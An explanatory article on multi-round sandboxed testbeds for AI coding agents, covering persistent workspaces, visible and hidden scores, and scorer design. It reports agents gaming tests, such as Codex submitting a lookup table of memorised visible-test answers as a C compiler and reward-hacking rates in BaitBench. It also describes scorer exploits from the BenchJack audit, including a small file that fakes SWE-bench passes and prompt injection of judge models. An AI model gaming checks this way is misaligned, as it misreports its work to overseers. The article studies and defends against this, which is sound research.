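# Sandboxed testbeds for studying multi-round AI agent behaviour on software tasks

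## What a multi-round software testbed is

A multi-round software testbed is an experiment in which an AI agent works repeatedly on the same set of files. In each round, the agent receives an instruction and edits the files, an automated scorer grades the result, and the agent learns something about the grade. The next round starts with the edited files still in place, and the whole cycle runs inside a closed environment. Researchers build these testbeds to find out whether an agent can keep a growing program working, or to find out what it does when it can raise its grade without doing the work.

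### Agents, tests and containers

A coding agent is a large language model that can use a computer through a surrounding program called a harness. The model only produces text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, such as to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the model writes its next request. Each request and its output make up a tool call. The set of tools can be very small. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), each agent could list files, read and write them, run the visible tests and submit, with at most 20 tool calls.

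Any result therefore measures a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions. The harness can matter a good deal. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 under six harnesses on *LoopsBench*, a collection of 112 long programming tasks. The model completed 18.75% of the tasks under the best harness and 7.14% under the worst.

The scorer is usually a test suite, which is a collection of tests. Each test is a short program that calls the software with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The percentage of tests that pass can serve as the score. Many testbeds keep two suites. One produces a visible score that the agent can try to raise, and the other produces a hidden score from tests the agent is not meant to see.

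A container is a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and installed programs. Researchers can start one from a stored copy, let the agent work inside it, take the files out and delete the rest. Containers and network access rules make up most of the sandbox, the technical boundary around the agent. Li and colleagues use two containers. The agent edits files in the first. The second holds the full test suite and periodically receives copies of the agent's files, so nothing the agent writes can alter those tests.

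### Tool calls, rounds and runs

A tool call is a single action. A round is one cycle of instruction, editing and scoring, and may contain many tool calls. A run is one agent's full sequence of rounds on a task. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 10 actions in a round and up to 30 rounds in a run, while *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) allowed 30 actions in a round and had 15 rounds. Terms vary between papers ("trial" for a run, "checkpoint" or "iteration" for a round), so it is worth checking what each count refers to before comparing results.

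A testbed can also let the agent decide when a round ends and whether to start another. In the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), the prompt encourages agents to repeat a cycle of editing, scoring and logging until time runs out, but no program enforces it.

The common form fits in a few symbols, which extend the notation of Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*. Write W(0) for the workspace (the files and programs that the agent can read, edit or run) as the researchers first supply it. In round i the agent A receives an instruction x(i) and feedback f(i−1) on the previous round, and turns the old workspace into a new one:

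W(i) = A( x(i), f(i−1), W(i−1) )

The scorer then computes a visible score v(i) and a hidden score h(i) from W(i). The score gap is the difference:

g(i) = v(i) − h(i)

The feedback before the first round, f(0), is empty. Later feedback typically contains v(i−1), perhaps with the list of failed tests, and leaves out h(i−1). Because W(i−1) appears on the right-hand side of the first equation, every edit is an input to all later rounds.

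Testbeds differ in the instructions and feedback they give the agent. The instruction may change each round ("now support a second file format") or stay much the same ("raise the score further"). There may be no feedback at all. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the new specification and the agent's own previous files, and does not show it the scores.

### An invented example

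As a hypothetical example, suppose a small repository holds a program that converts written dates, such as "the first Monday of May 2024", into numerical form. There are 20 visible tests and 100 hidden ones. The agent is told to make the tests pass and works for three rounds.

| Round | What the agent did | Visible score | Hidden score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote rules for ordinary dates | 60 | 58 | 2 |
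| 2 | Added a general rule for weekdays | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 3 | Replaced the weekday rule with a table of memorised answers | 100 | 61 | 39 |

After round 2, three visible tests still fail, all on awkward weekday phrases. In round 3, the agent replaces the general rule with a table that maps the weekday phrases in the visible tests to their expected answers. All 20 visible tests now pass, but the hidden score drops by 19 points because the hidden tests use other phrases, which the old rule handled and the table does not contain.

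The final hidden score of 61 shows that the program is unfinished, which someone who saw only the final visible score of 100 would miss. But an agent that climbed slowly to 61 and got stuck would have ended with the same hidden score. The sequence of scores shows that this agent had a program that scored 80 on the hidden tests and gave it up to pass three more visible tests. It also shows where to look for the cause, which is the difference between W(2) and W(3), where the table is easy to see. The gaps of 2 and 5 points in the earlier rounds don't need the same attention, since a single visible test is worth 5 points.

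Something close to this happened in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, used the compiler already installed on the machine to work out what each visible test program should print, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program wrapped around the agent picked the table because its visible score was higher, so both the model and the selection rule were responsible for the result.

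Some large gaps between visible and hidden test scores come from faulty code rather than deliberate exploits (methods that raise the score without doing the task as intended). On a database task in the same study, a program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work in combination. Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare.

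### From single issues to files that persist

The multi-round form is recent. Early coding benchmarks mostly posed self-contained problems with solutions of a few lines. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used real projects instead. A model received a bug report or feature request (an "issue") from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code at the time, and produced one set of edits, which was checked once using the project's tests. To find issues whose solutions could be checked this way, they started from about 90,000 code changes by human developers and kept the 2,294 in which at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

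In the notation above, SWE-bench stops at W(1). Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, call this "snapshot-based" evaluation and object that a brittle, hard-coded fix can pass the same tests as a clean, extensible one. The difference shows only when the program has to change again. Their "evolution-based" benchmark starts from an old version of a real project and aims for one that is on average 233 days newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent compares the current code with the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, which a second agent implements. Because the requirements depend on the current files, a bad edit creates more work in later rounds. Most of the 20 models tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test.

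Besides scoring each round, a testbed must have the agent continue from its own files. A benchmark that starts every task from the developers' code never exposes an agent to its own earlier changes, so it cannot measure how much harder those changes make later work (*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, 2026). Orlanski and colleagues illustrate this effect with a code-search tool that the agent builds over five rounds. The first specification covers only Python files; the second adds JavaScript and C++; the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-coded Python into the core of the program in round 1 has to rewrite the core in round 2 and again in round 5. If the researchers replaced the agent's code with a well-designed reference solution between rounds, the agent would not have to do this extra work.

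### Capability and conduct

SWE-CI, SlopCodeBench and LoopsBench all measure capability, specifically whether an agent can add to a program over many steps without breaking what is already built. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents did not often manage this. The strongest combination in LoopsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness with an outer loop to keep it going, completed 25.00% of the tasks. In SlopCodeBench, the best agent met every requirement so far at 14.8% of the 196 scoring points, and none of the 15 agents completed a whole problem without a failure. Newer models have been released since, and the rise in SWE-bench scores suggests these figures will soon be out of date.

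Other testbeds measure what an agent does when it could raise its score by improper means, which is a matter of propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. A model may well be able to do something that it tends not to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it "tends" to do.

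BaitBench is a conduct testbed. The agent edits a solution file and can score it on a public test set as often as it likes, using a scorer it can read but not change. The data contain a planted shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't help on a hidden set. Two of the three tasks also have an honest solution, so the agent doesn't have to take the shortcut. Across seven agents, two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, which means exploiting the scorer.

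Measuring capability and studying conduct place opposite demands on a testbed's design. To measure capability, every shortcut should be closed, because an exploited score overstates what the agent can do. To study conduct, the shortcut has to stay open and the records have to show whether the agent took it. It is also hard to measure either one separately from the other. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of reward hacking in BaitBench, 20.8%, but it logged no experiment in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Among the runs in which it did, the rate was 46.8%. An agent that barely starts on a task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so a low exploit rate from a weak agent is poor evidence of good conduct.

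Researchers can study both questions in one workspace, as the invented date program shows. Round 3 is a failure to preserve working code in terms of capability, and a choice of memorised answers over a general rule in terms of conduct.

### Why software

Much of what makes software convenient for testing agents' capabilities also makes it convenient for testing their conduct. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes code as executable, inspectable and stateful, meaning that a machine can run it, people and programs can read it, and it carries the state of the work from one step to the next.

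Because the testbed can run the agent's code, the grade need not rest on the agent's own account. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A travel-booking agent may end by saying that it made a reservation, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, the same check is easy to do by running the program.

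Inspection matters more for studying an agent's conduct. In the date program, the log of tool calls would show the agent opening the visible tests, and a line-by-line comparison of two saved workspaces would show that it added the table and removed the rule. Few other kinds of office work leave such a complete record. Saved workspaces also let researchers measure decay in the code that a pass rate doesn't capture. Orlanski and colleagues went through the files from every round and calculated how much of each program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated. That share rose during 77% of the runs.

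## The workspace and what carries over between rounds

Researchers choose a testbed's persistent state, which is whatever survives from one round to the next, and their choice limits how they can explain a score that changes over a run. Two testbeds can give an agent the same instruction in round 6 and still measure different things if one keeps the files the agent wrote over the first five rounds and the whole conversation, while the other gives it an engineer's clean solution and no information about those rounds.

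### Which files exist and which the agent may change

The simplest starting point is an empty folder. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues have the agent write every program from scratch, so any problems with old code in later rounds come from the agent's own work. Other testbeds start from existing projects. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 chains of five rounds, built on five mature Python libraries, to test whether agents call a library's existing functions or rewrite them. Starting from an empty folder would rule out this test in round 1, because there would be no code to reuse. EvoCode-Bench (Shen and colleagues) and *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of 69 tasks with 5 to 15 dependent steps each, both include some tasks that start from an empty folder and others that start from existing code.

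An existing project usually contains material that reveals answers. Ma and colleagues delete the version history, because the log would show later changes. They also delete the library's tests, which often spell out the conventions the agent is supposed to discover by reading the code. They keep only the test helpers the library needs in order to run.

Editing rights also affect what a testbed can measure. In EvoCode-Bench the agent has a command line inside the container and can rewrite any part of its program or install software. Ma and colleagues instead require one new file per round at a fixed path, and they instruct the agent in the prompt not to modify existing files. This makes each round's contribution easy to score. But an agent that notices a clumsy round 2 function in round 4 is not supposed to fix it, so duplicated code can only accumulate, and the study can't show whether the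 agent would have removed it.

EvoCode-Bench keeps the whole container from round to round, including any software the agent has installed. SlopCodeBench starts a fresh container each round and keeps only the working folder, so the prompt tells the agent to list the packages it needs in a file.

### One long conversation or a fresh session

EvoCode-Bench runs each task as a single agent session, much like a developer working with an assistant through an afternoon. The agent can look up why it did something earlier. By round 10, though, the transcript is very long, so a falling score could come from the length of the transcript or from the files.

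When each round starts in a fresh session, the agent has no transcript and knows its earlier work only through the files and the new instruction. SlopCodeBench works this way, and CodeClash also relies on the codebase as the agent's memory. Ma and colleagues also used fresh sessions in their study of 3,000 rounds from eight combinations of model and harness. For each round, they identified which of the agent's earlier functions a good solution would build on, and measured the share of these that the agent's new code called. The average share fell from 83.9% in round 2 to 69.1% in round 5.

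The agents did find the existing code, opening at least 98.9% of the relevant earlier functions in every combination. In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function in round 4 that centres a column of numbers within groups. The round 5 instruction listed that function, and the agent read its full source, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file. The reference solution needs only 68 lines because it calls the existing function. The agent's version passed all ten tests, so the pass rate does not reflect the duplication.

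Ma and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to the agent's "own disposition to build on existing code", but their follow-up experiment suggests that this explanation needs qualifying. They kept the files the same and varied only the handover note, the part of the instruction that told one agent (Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode harness) about earlier rounds. The agent reused 30.0% of the relevant functions with no note, 67.8% with a list of the functions' names, inputs and behaviour, and 29.2% with the complete source code pasted in. The list raised reuse by almost 38 points, whereas the same agent's reuse fell by 24 points between rounds 2 and 5. The list also encouraged reuse and the pasted source did not, so, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the encouragement.

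Some agents also keep their own notes between sessions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes MemRepair, a program-repair system that stores failed checks so that it can learn from them in later attempts. MemRepair does not restore an earlier version of its memory when a stored fix turns out to be wrong, so an error can persist in the notes after someone has cleaned up the files.

### Whether a failed round ends the run

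EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. After every round, the scorer runs cumulative tests, which check the new requirement and all earlier ones still in force. *ProductWebBench* (2026) applies the same principle to websites. Once the agent passes a check, the harness repeats it after every later edit.

In one EvoCode-Bench task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing tables of data over 15 rounds. Round 5 replaces one checksum format with another, round 10 renames the field that holds the checksum, and round 15 changes the format used for snapshots. An agent that edits only the snapshot code in round 15 will fail if its program still writes the field name that was replaced in round 10. When a new requirement replaces an old one, EvoCode-Bench updates the tests to match.

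The agent receives the next instruction only if every test passes. The first failure ends the run, and all remaining rounds score zero, a rule Shen and colleagues call fail-stop scoring. They considered letting agents continue after a failure but rejected the idea because they could not have told whether a later failure came from mishandling the new instruction or from being unable to repair the earlier damage.

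Fail-stop scoring ends a run when the agent fails a test, so it can't measure recovery. This also limits research on conduct, because an agent that has just failed a test has an obvious reason to look for an exploit, and the run ends before researchers can see whether it does.

Ma and colleagues continue after a failed round. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) does the same in a benchmark where 20 requests arrive one at a time on the same codebase, regardless of the previous request's result.

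Shen and colleagues give each agent four runs at every task. Let r(t,a,i) be 1 if run a on task t passes round i, and 0 otherwise. Let N(t) be the number of rounds in task t, and T the number of tasks. The multi-round score is:

MT@4 = (1/T) Σₜ [ (1/N(t)) Σᵢ maxₐ r(t,a,i) ], with a running from 1 to 4

Every round after a failure counts as zero, so the maximum is the score of the run that got furthest. If the four runs at a ten-round task pass 2, 3, 3 and 6 rounds before failing, the task scores 0.6.

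### The agent's own files or a reference solution

The same benchmark has a second mode, in which the agent does not inherit its own work. Before round i, the harness applies the engineers' reference solutions for all earlier rounds and hands the result to the agent, which attempts that round once. With s(t,i) equal to 1 if the agent passes, the single-round score is:

SR = Σₜ Σᵢ s(t,i) / Σₜ N(t)

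SR measures whether an agent can carry out an instruction when everything beneath it is sound. These are the results for five of the 13 agents, in per cent:

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |

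SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for every agent except MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Opus 4.6 has the highest SR but ranks third on MT@4.

Opus 4.6's MT@4 and SR scores are calculated differently, so the 34.9 points between them don't directly measure the damage the agent does to its own workspace. MT@4 takes the best of four runs while SR allows one attempt, which raises MT@4 relative to SR and so hides part of any real gap. MT@4 also averages by task and SR by round. An agent that completed a 5-round task and failed a 15-round task in the first round would score 50 averaged by task and 25 averaged by round. The difference in averaging seems to matter little here. The 13 agents' MT@4 scores average about 25, and weighting the published round-by-round pass rates by the number of tasks that reach each round gives about 24.

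Fail-stop scoring is a bigger problem for this reading, because ordinary failures compound across rounds. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each round regardless of file quality, a single run has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through five rounds. The agent's success rate from reference files would still be 80%, so there would be a gap even if the workspace had not decayed. Taking the best of four runs reduces this gap by an amount that depends on how much the runs differ.

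Accounting for this makes the round-by-round figures look less like decay. Averaged over the 13 agents, the MT@4 pass rate falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3% in rounds 2 to 5. Every task has at least five rounds, so dividing each rate by the one before gives the share of surviving agent–task pairs that also survive the next round: 78%, 74%, 85% and 93%. The survivors do not get worse, but they are increasingly the strong agents on the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that inherited code is harmless.

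Shen and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, in which agents could solve 57.0% of failed multi-round records when they started from reference files. The failed records seem to include rounds the agents never attempted, since 2,931 are counted as failures at round 7, while the paper's token-use records contain only 54 failing trials at round 6. If an agent never reached a round, solving it from reference files shows that the agent could carry out the instruction, but shows nothing about the state of its own files.

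In 87–90% of the labelled failures, the primary fault was that the agent had not implemented a required behaviour. Regressions, where an edit breaks something that used to work, made up 2.4% of failures in rounds that only added features and 11.2% in rounds that corrected earlier behaviour. These figures also suggest that broken old code was not the main cause of failure. However, poor existing code can make a new feature harder to implement, so it may have contributed to some of the unimplemented behaviours.

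*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* is better suited to the question. It tests the same later request on human code, agent code that passed its tests, and unverified agent code. Comparing the first two shows whether an agent's correct code is harder to build on than a human's, and adding the third shows how much the agent's mistakes hinder later work.

### How the code itself changes

SlopCodeBench tracks code quality as well as correctness, over 36 problems and 196 rounds. It reports correctness at three levels of strictness. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds, every test of the new requirements in 28.1%, and the core tests of those requirements in 66.8%. So in almost half of the rounds where it passed every test of the new requirements, it failed at least one older test.

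Of the two quality measures, structural erosion is the one described earlier, the share of complexity in already complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

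A hypothetical program has two functions. One has a CC of 5 and 25 lines, for a mass of 25; the other has a CC of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200. Erosion is 200/225, or 0.89. Splitting the large function into simple pieces would reduce erosion to zero.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

Verbosity = (lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code, or that duplicate other code) / (all lines)

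A line that meets both conditions counts once.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion in 77%. In one eight-round problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared helper.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 human-run Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

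| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion growth per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Verbosity growth per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The difference in levels is large, and the popularity of the human projects doesn't explain it, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars average 0.33 for erosion, close to the overall figure. The growth rates are harder to compare because a round adds a whole set of features, while two sampled commits may be one small fix or years apart. Verbosity also rose over time in 68% of the human projects with enough history to tell, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

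Erosion describes the state of the code but does little to predict when the program will break. Its correlation is −0.018 with the next round's pass rate and 0.167 with the next round's cost. The number of lines predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

Prompting changed the initial quality of the code more than the trend over later rounds. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's mean erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds it got fully correct also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most combinations of model and prompt, the code still got worse as the rounds went on.

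Newer models have not raised the share of fully correct rounds by much. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 16.33% of rounds fully correct (32 rounds, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gets 14.29% fully correct, although it passes the core tests in 73.98% of rounds. At least on this benchmark, models seem to be improving much more slowly at keeping every older feature intact than at fixing single issues.

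### Inherited errors that look like changed conduct

In the invented date program from the previous section, the agent replaced a general rule with a table of memorised answers in round 3. Suppose the run had continued to round 10, with a new date format each time and the table still in place. After two rounds of honest work, the visible score could then exceed the hidden score by a wide margin in all eight remaining rounds. The agent would have made only one decision to cheat, with the table carried forward in the files, but a plot of the gaps might suggest that it had turned to cheating as the work got harder. If each round opened a fresh session, the agent in round 7 might not know that the table was an exploit.

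Comparing W(6) with W(7) would show whether the agent extended the table in round 7, left it unchanged or removed it. Researchers can also rerun round 7 from a reference solution, with the same instruction and a fresh session. If the agent then writes a general rule, the inherited files or the earlier conversation probably caused its behaviour in the original run. If it builds a new table, the cause is more likely the task, the prompt or the model.

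Cumulative measures can mislead in the same way. Ma and colleagues report that the share of task chains containing a reimplemented function rises from 13.8% in round 1 to 50.8% in round 5. Once a chain contains a duplicate, it counts in every later round, so the share can't fall. If the chance of a first duplicate stayed at 13.8% in every round, the share would reach 52% by round 5 (1 − 0.862⁵). The rise is therefore not evidence that agents become more prone to duplicate. The fall in reuse from 83.9% to 69.1% is better evidence of a change because that rate is calculated separately for each round, though the later rounds also set different tasks.

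When an agent performs worse over multiple rounds than in a single round, the drop may be unrelated to the code it inherits. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested models on the same tasks, with the same scorer, in two forms. The best models solved roughly 50% when they received the full specification at once and 25–27% when a user revealed the requirements over many turns. Most multi-round testbeds also reveal requirements gradually, so researchers need a comparison that holds this constant before they attribute a drop to the agent's earlier edits.

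Fail-stop scoring adds a selection effect, because researchers can observe only the surviving agents in late rounds. Shen and colleagues found that mid-tier agents began leaving obsolete behaviour in place around round 5, which they had not done in rounds 1 to 4. These agents had only then reached the rounds where superseded requirements accumulate, and most of the weaker agents had already dropped out. Successive rounds of one run are also not independent observations, which matters when researchers calculate rates from them.

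## The scorer, its visible tests and its hidden tests

If the scorer grades some rounds incorrectly, a score can fall over ten rounds even though the agent's program didn't get worse. A scorer can pass work that doesn't do the task or fail work that does. Either error changes the score gap, which many researchers use to study agent behaviour.

### How a submission becomes a number

A typical scorer collects the agent's files, builds them into a runnable program, runs the tests, reads their output and converts it into a number. Every step relies on something the agent may have been able to change.

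| Step | What the scorer relies on | What the agent may have altered |
|---|---|---|
| Collect files | The folder holds the original project plus an honest solution | Test files, settings, extra files |
| Build | The compiler, libraries and build instructions are the standard ones | Build scripts, installed packages |
| Run tests | Nothing interferes with the tests while they run | Any code that runs alongside them |
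| Read output | The log or result file came from the tests | Printed messages, or a result file written in advance |
| Return a number | A missing result counts as a failure | Output that makes the scoring code crash |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found a real instance of the last row in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. When the benchmark's scoring code crashes on a submission, it records no score, and the later steps do not treat the missing score as a failure.

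In a multi-round testbed, such changes can persist from one round to the next. If all rounds share one container and the scorer runs there too, a package that the agent replaced in round 2 will still be there when the scorer builds the program in round 9.

### Tests that run among the agent's files

SWE-bench shows that a scorer can give wrong results even when it protects its tests. It applies the agent's edits inside a container, restores its own test files in case the agent has rewritten them, and runs the tests in the same container. But it leaves any other files the agent created, and the test program automatically loads certain files in a project. Code in such a file runs inside the test program and can change the results before the scorer reads them. Wang and colleagues showed that a nine-line file of this kind makes almost every task count as solved without fixing any bugs.

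The scorer's underlying fault is that it accepts a report from a place where the agent's code was running. Restoring more files is only a partial fix, because the agent's solution has to run for the tests to check it. A more robust design would run the solution in one place and determine whether it passed in another that the agent's code can't reach.

Wang and colleagues went through reported incidents on many benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight patterns.

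| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes affect grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a language model acting as judge |
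| Weak string matching | An answer passes because the right word appears somewhere in it |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts a log or result file that the agent could have influenced |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

The patterns overlap. Wang and colleagues classify the SWE-bench flaw under isolation failure in one place and under untrusted output in another, so their counts for each pattern are less reliable than the total.

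They also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent maps the scoring process, searches for the eight patterns, then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. On ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection in which the exploit worked on only one group of tasks.

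These results show how far an agent could inflate a score, not how often agents do so. BenchJack reads the scoring code and is instructed to look for exploits, while an agent in an ordinary run usually has neither the code nor those instructions. The audit still matters for research on conduct. If a researcher plants one shortcut and counts how many agents take it, an agent that exploits a different, unplanned flaw could be counted as honest.

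Patching the flaws one at a time had mixed success. One round of fixes stopped almost all the original exploits, but when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and on two of them it reached zero, though a different auditor might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches work where the original design already separates the agent from the scorer, and that the other benchmarks need a redesign.

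### Replay grading

One such redesign is to grade a rebuilt copy of the agent's work. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, do this for 136 tasks in which an agent writes the configuration that turns an application into a running service. Without a rebuild, an agent could start the service by hand and leave behind configuration files that don't work. Their procedure, replay grading, has four steps:

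1. The harness collects only the files that the task declares in advance as the submission.
2. It destroys the environment in which the agent worked.
3. It places the collected files over a clean copy of the project and builds everything again in a new sandbox.
4. It runs hidden checks on the result.

In slightly simplified notation, the score of a workspace w is:

s(w) = Φ( C, Deploy( Π(w), F ) )

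Π(w) stands for the declared files, F for the clean project files, C for the hidden checks and Φ for the rule that turns the check results into a score. The score depends on the workspace only through Π(w), so two workspaces with the same declared files should get the same score. A service started by hand, a replaced compiler or a result file written in advance has no effect on the score.

The checks come in four layers, and each layer scores 1 if all its checks pass and 0 otherwise. The layers are build (b), readiness (r), behaviour (e) and conformance (c). Readiness means that the services start and stay up, behaviour means that they answer requests correctly, and conformance means that they comply with rules such as keeping passwords out of plain text.

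s = 0.25 × ( b + br + bre + brc )

The products mean that a submission gets no credit for behaviour or conformance unless it builds and becomes ready. A task counts as solved only when s = 1. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the best of the seven models tested, solved 75.0% of the tasks.

Before release, Ding and colleagues graded four prepared submissions for each task. The reference solution had to pass, and the other three had to fail: the untouched workspace, a mechanical copy of the specification into configuration files, and a generic program that does little more than answer on the right port. They had learned that this step was necessary from a pilot version, in which 58 of 61 constants in the hidden checks also appeared in the specifications. The mechanical copy solved the pilot tasks outright, which made the results worthless.

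None of the three no-effort submissions solves a task in the released version, but they do earn partial credit. The generic program averages 0.44, and the untouched workspace averages 0.418 on tasks that start from a broken configuration. If a testbed reported these partial scores to an agent after each round, a program that does nothing useful would appear to be almost halfway to the goal. Researchers can avoid misreading partial scores by publishing the score of an empty submission.

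Replay grading removes changes outside the declared files but not exploits inside them. The lookup table that Codex submitted as a C compiler would survive a rebuild because it was itself the submitted program. The file that defeats SWE-bench would also survive if the testbed declared the whole project folder as the submission. FDE-Bench adds protection by testing each service from outside, with requests that the checks generate at grading time, so stored answers are of little use. Ding and colleagues also tried three attacks on the checks, and none solved any of the 135 tasks they covered, although a health check that always reports success did get past the readiness layer. Ding and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, so an outsider might do better.

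FDE-Bench grades one submission per run. A harness could extend its method to many rounds by leaving the agent's environment running and grading a rebuilt copy after each round. Rebuilding takes time, but it would keep changes to the scoring environment from affecting later grades.

### How SpecBench measures the gap

SpecBench deals with the problem that a program can pass the visible tests without meeting the specification, which rebuilding can't solve. It has 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format (1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (110,000 lines). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test requires all three in one query. Each task has on average 59 visible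 and 93 hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues call a program's score gap, v − h, its reward hacking gap. They argue that the specification already requires the features to work together and that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites, as the reference solution does. They conclude that if the gap is above zero, the agent has gamed the visible tests.

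They ran three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, the last with several models. They also compared three outer search programs, which call the agent repeatedly and choose which version of the code to develop next. *Linear* improves a single version step by step. *Autoresearch* does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. *AIDE* maintains a branching tree of versions and expands the one with the best visible score.

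Most combinations of agent and search program scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three search programs. The gap was largest under Autoresearch for Codex and under AIDE for OpenCode, so no search program was consistently the worst.

The gap also increased with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The abstract gives the slope as 28 points but omits that it describes the worst runs. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

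Zhao and colleagues found that more search did not close the gap. Its average over the middle half of runs never fell to zero. With Codex and Claude Code, the gap started fairly small and grew in later steps, and the 90th percentile stayed high and often rose. The typical gap was flatter under Autoresearch.

An earlier study by the same team, attached as an appendix, found a steeper trend in two sets of optimisation tasks. In one set, agents sped up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole AI model with it. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up but no hidden one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

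### Why a positive gap doesn't establish gaming

An agent that tries to make the features work together and fails will also have a positive gap. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and errors in different features are independent. It would score 95 on tests of single features, about 81 (0.95⁴) on tests that combine four features, and about 60 on tests that combine ten. The gaps would be about 14 and 35 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap could grow with code size even if no agent gamed a test. Zhao and colleagues explain their size trend in a similar way, saying that the connections between parts of a program multiply faster than the tests of single features.

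Other findings in the paper also fit inability better than gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues write that the database program whose features worked only separately was not deliberate reward hacking, though it fits their definition of reward hacking.

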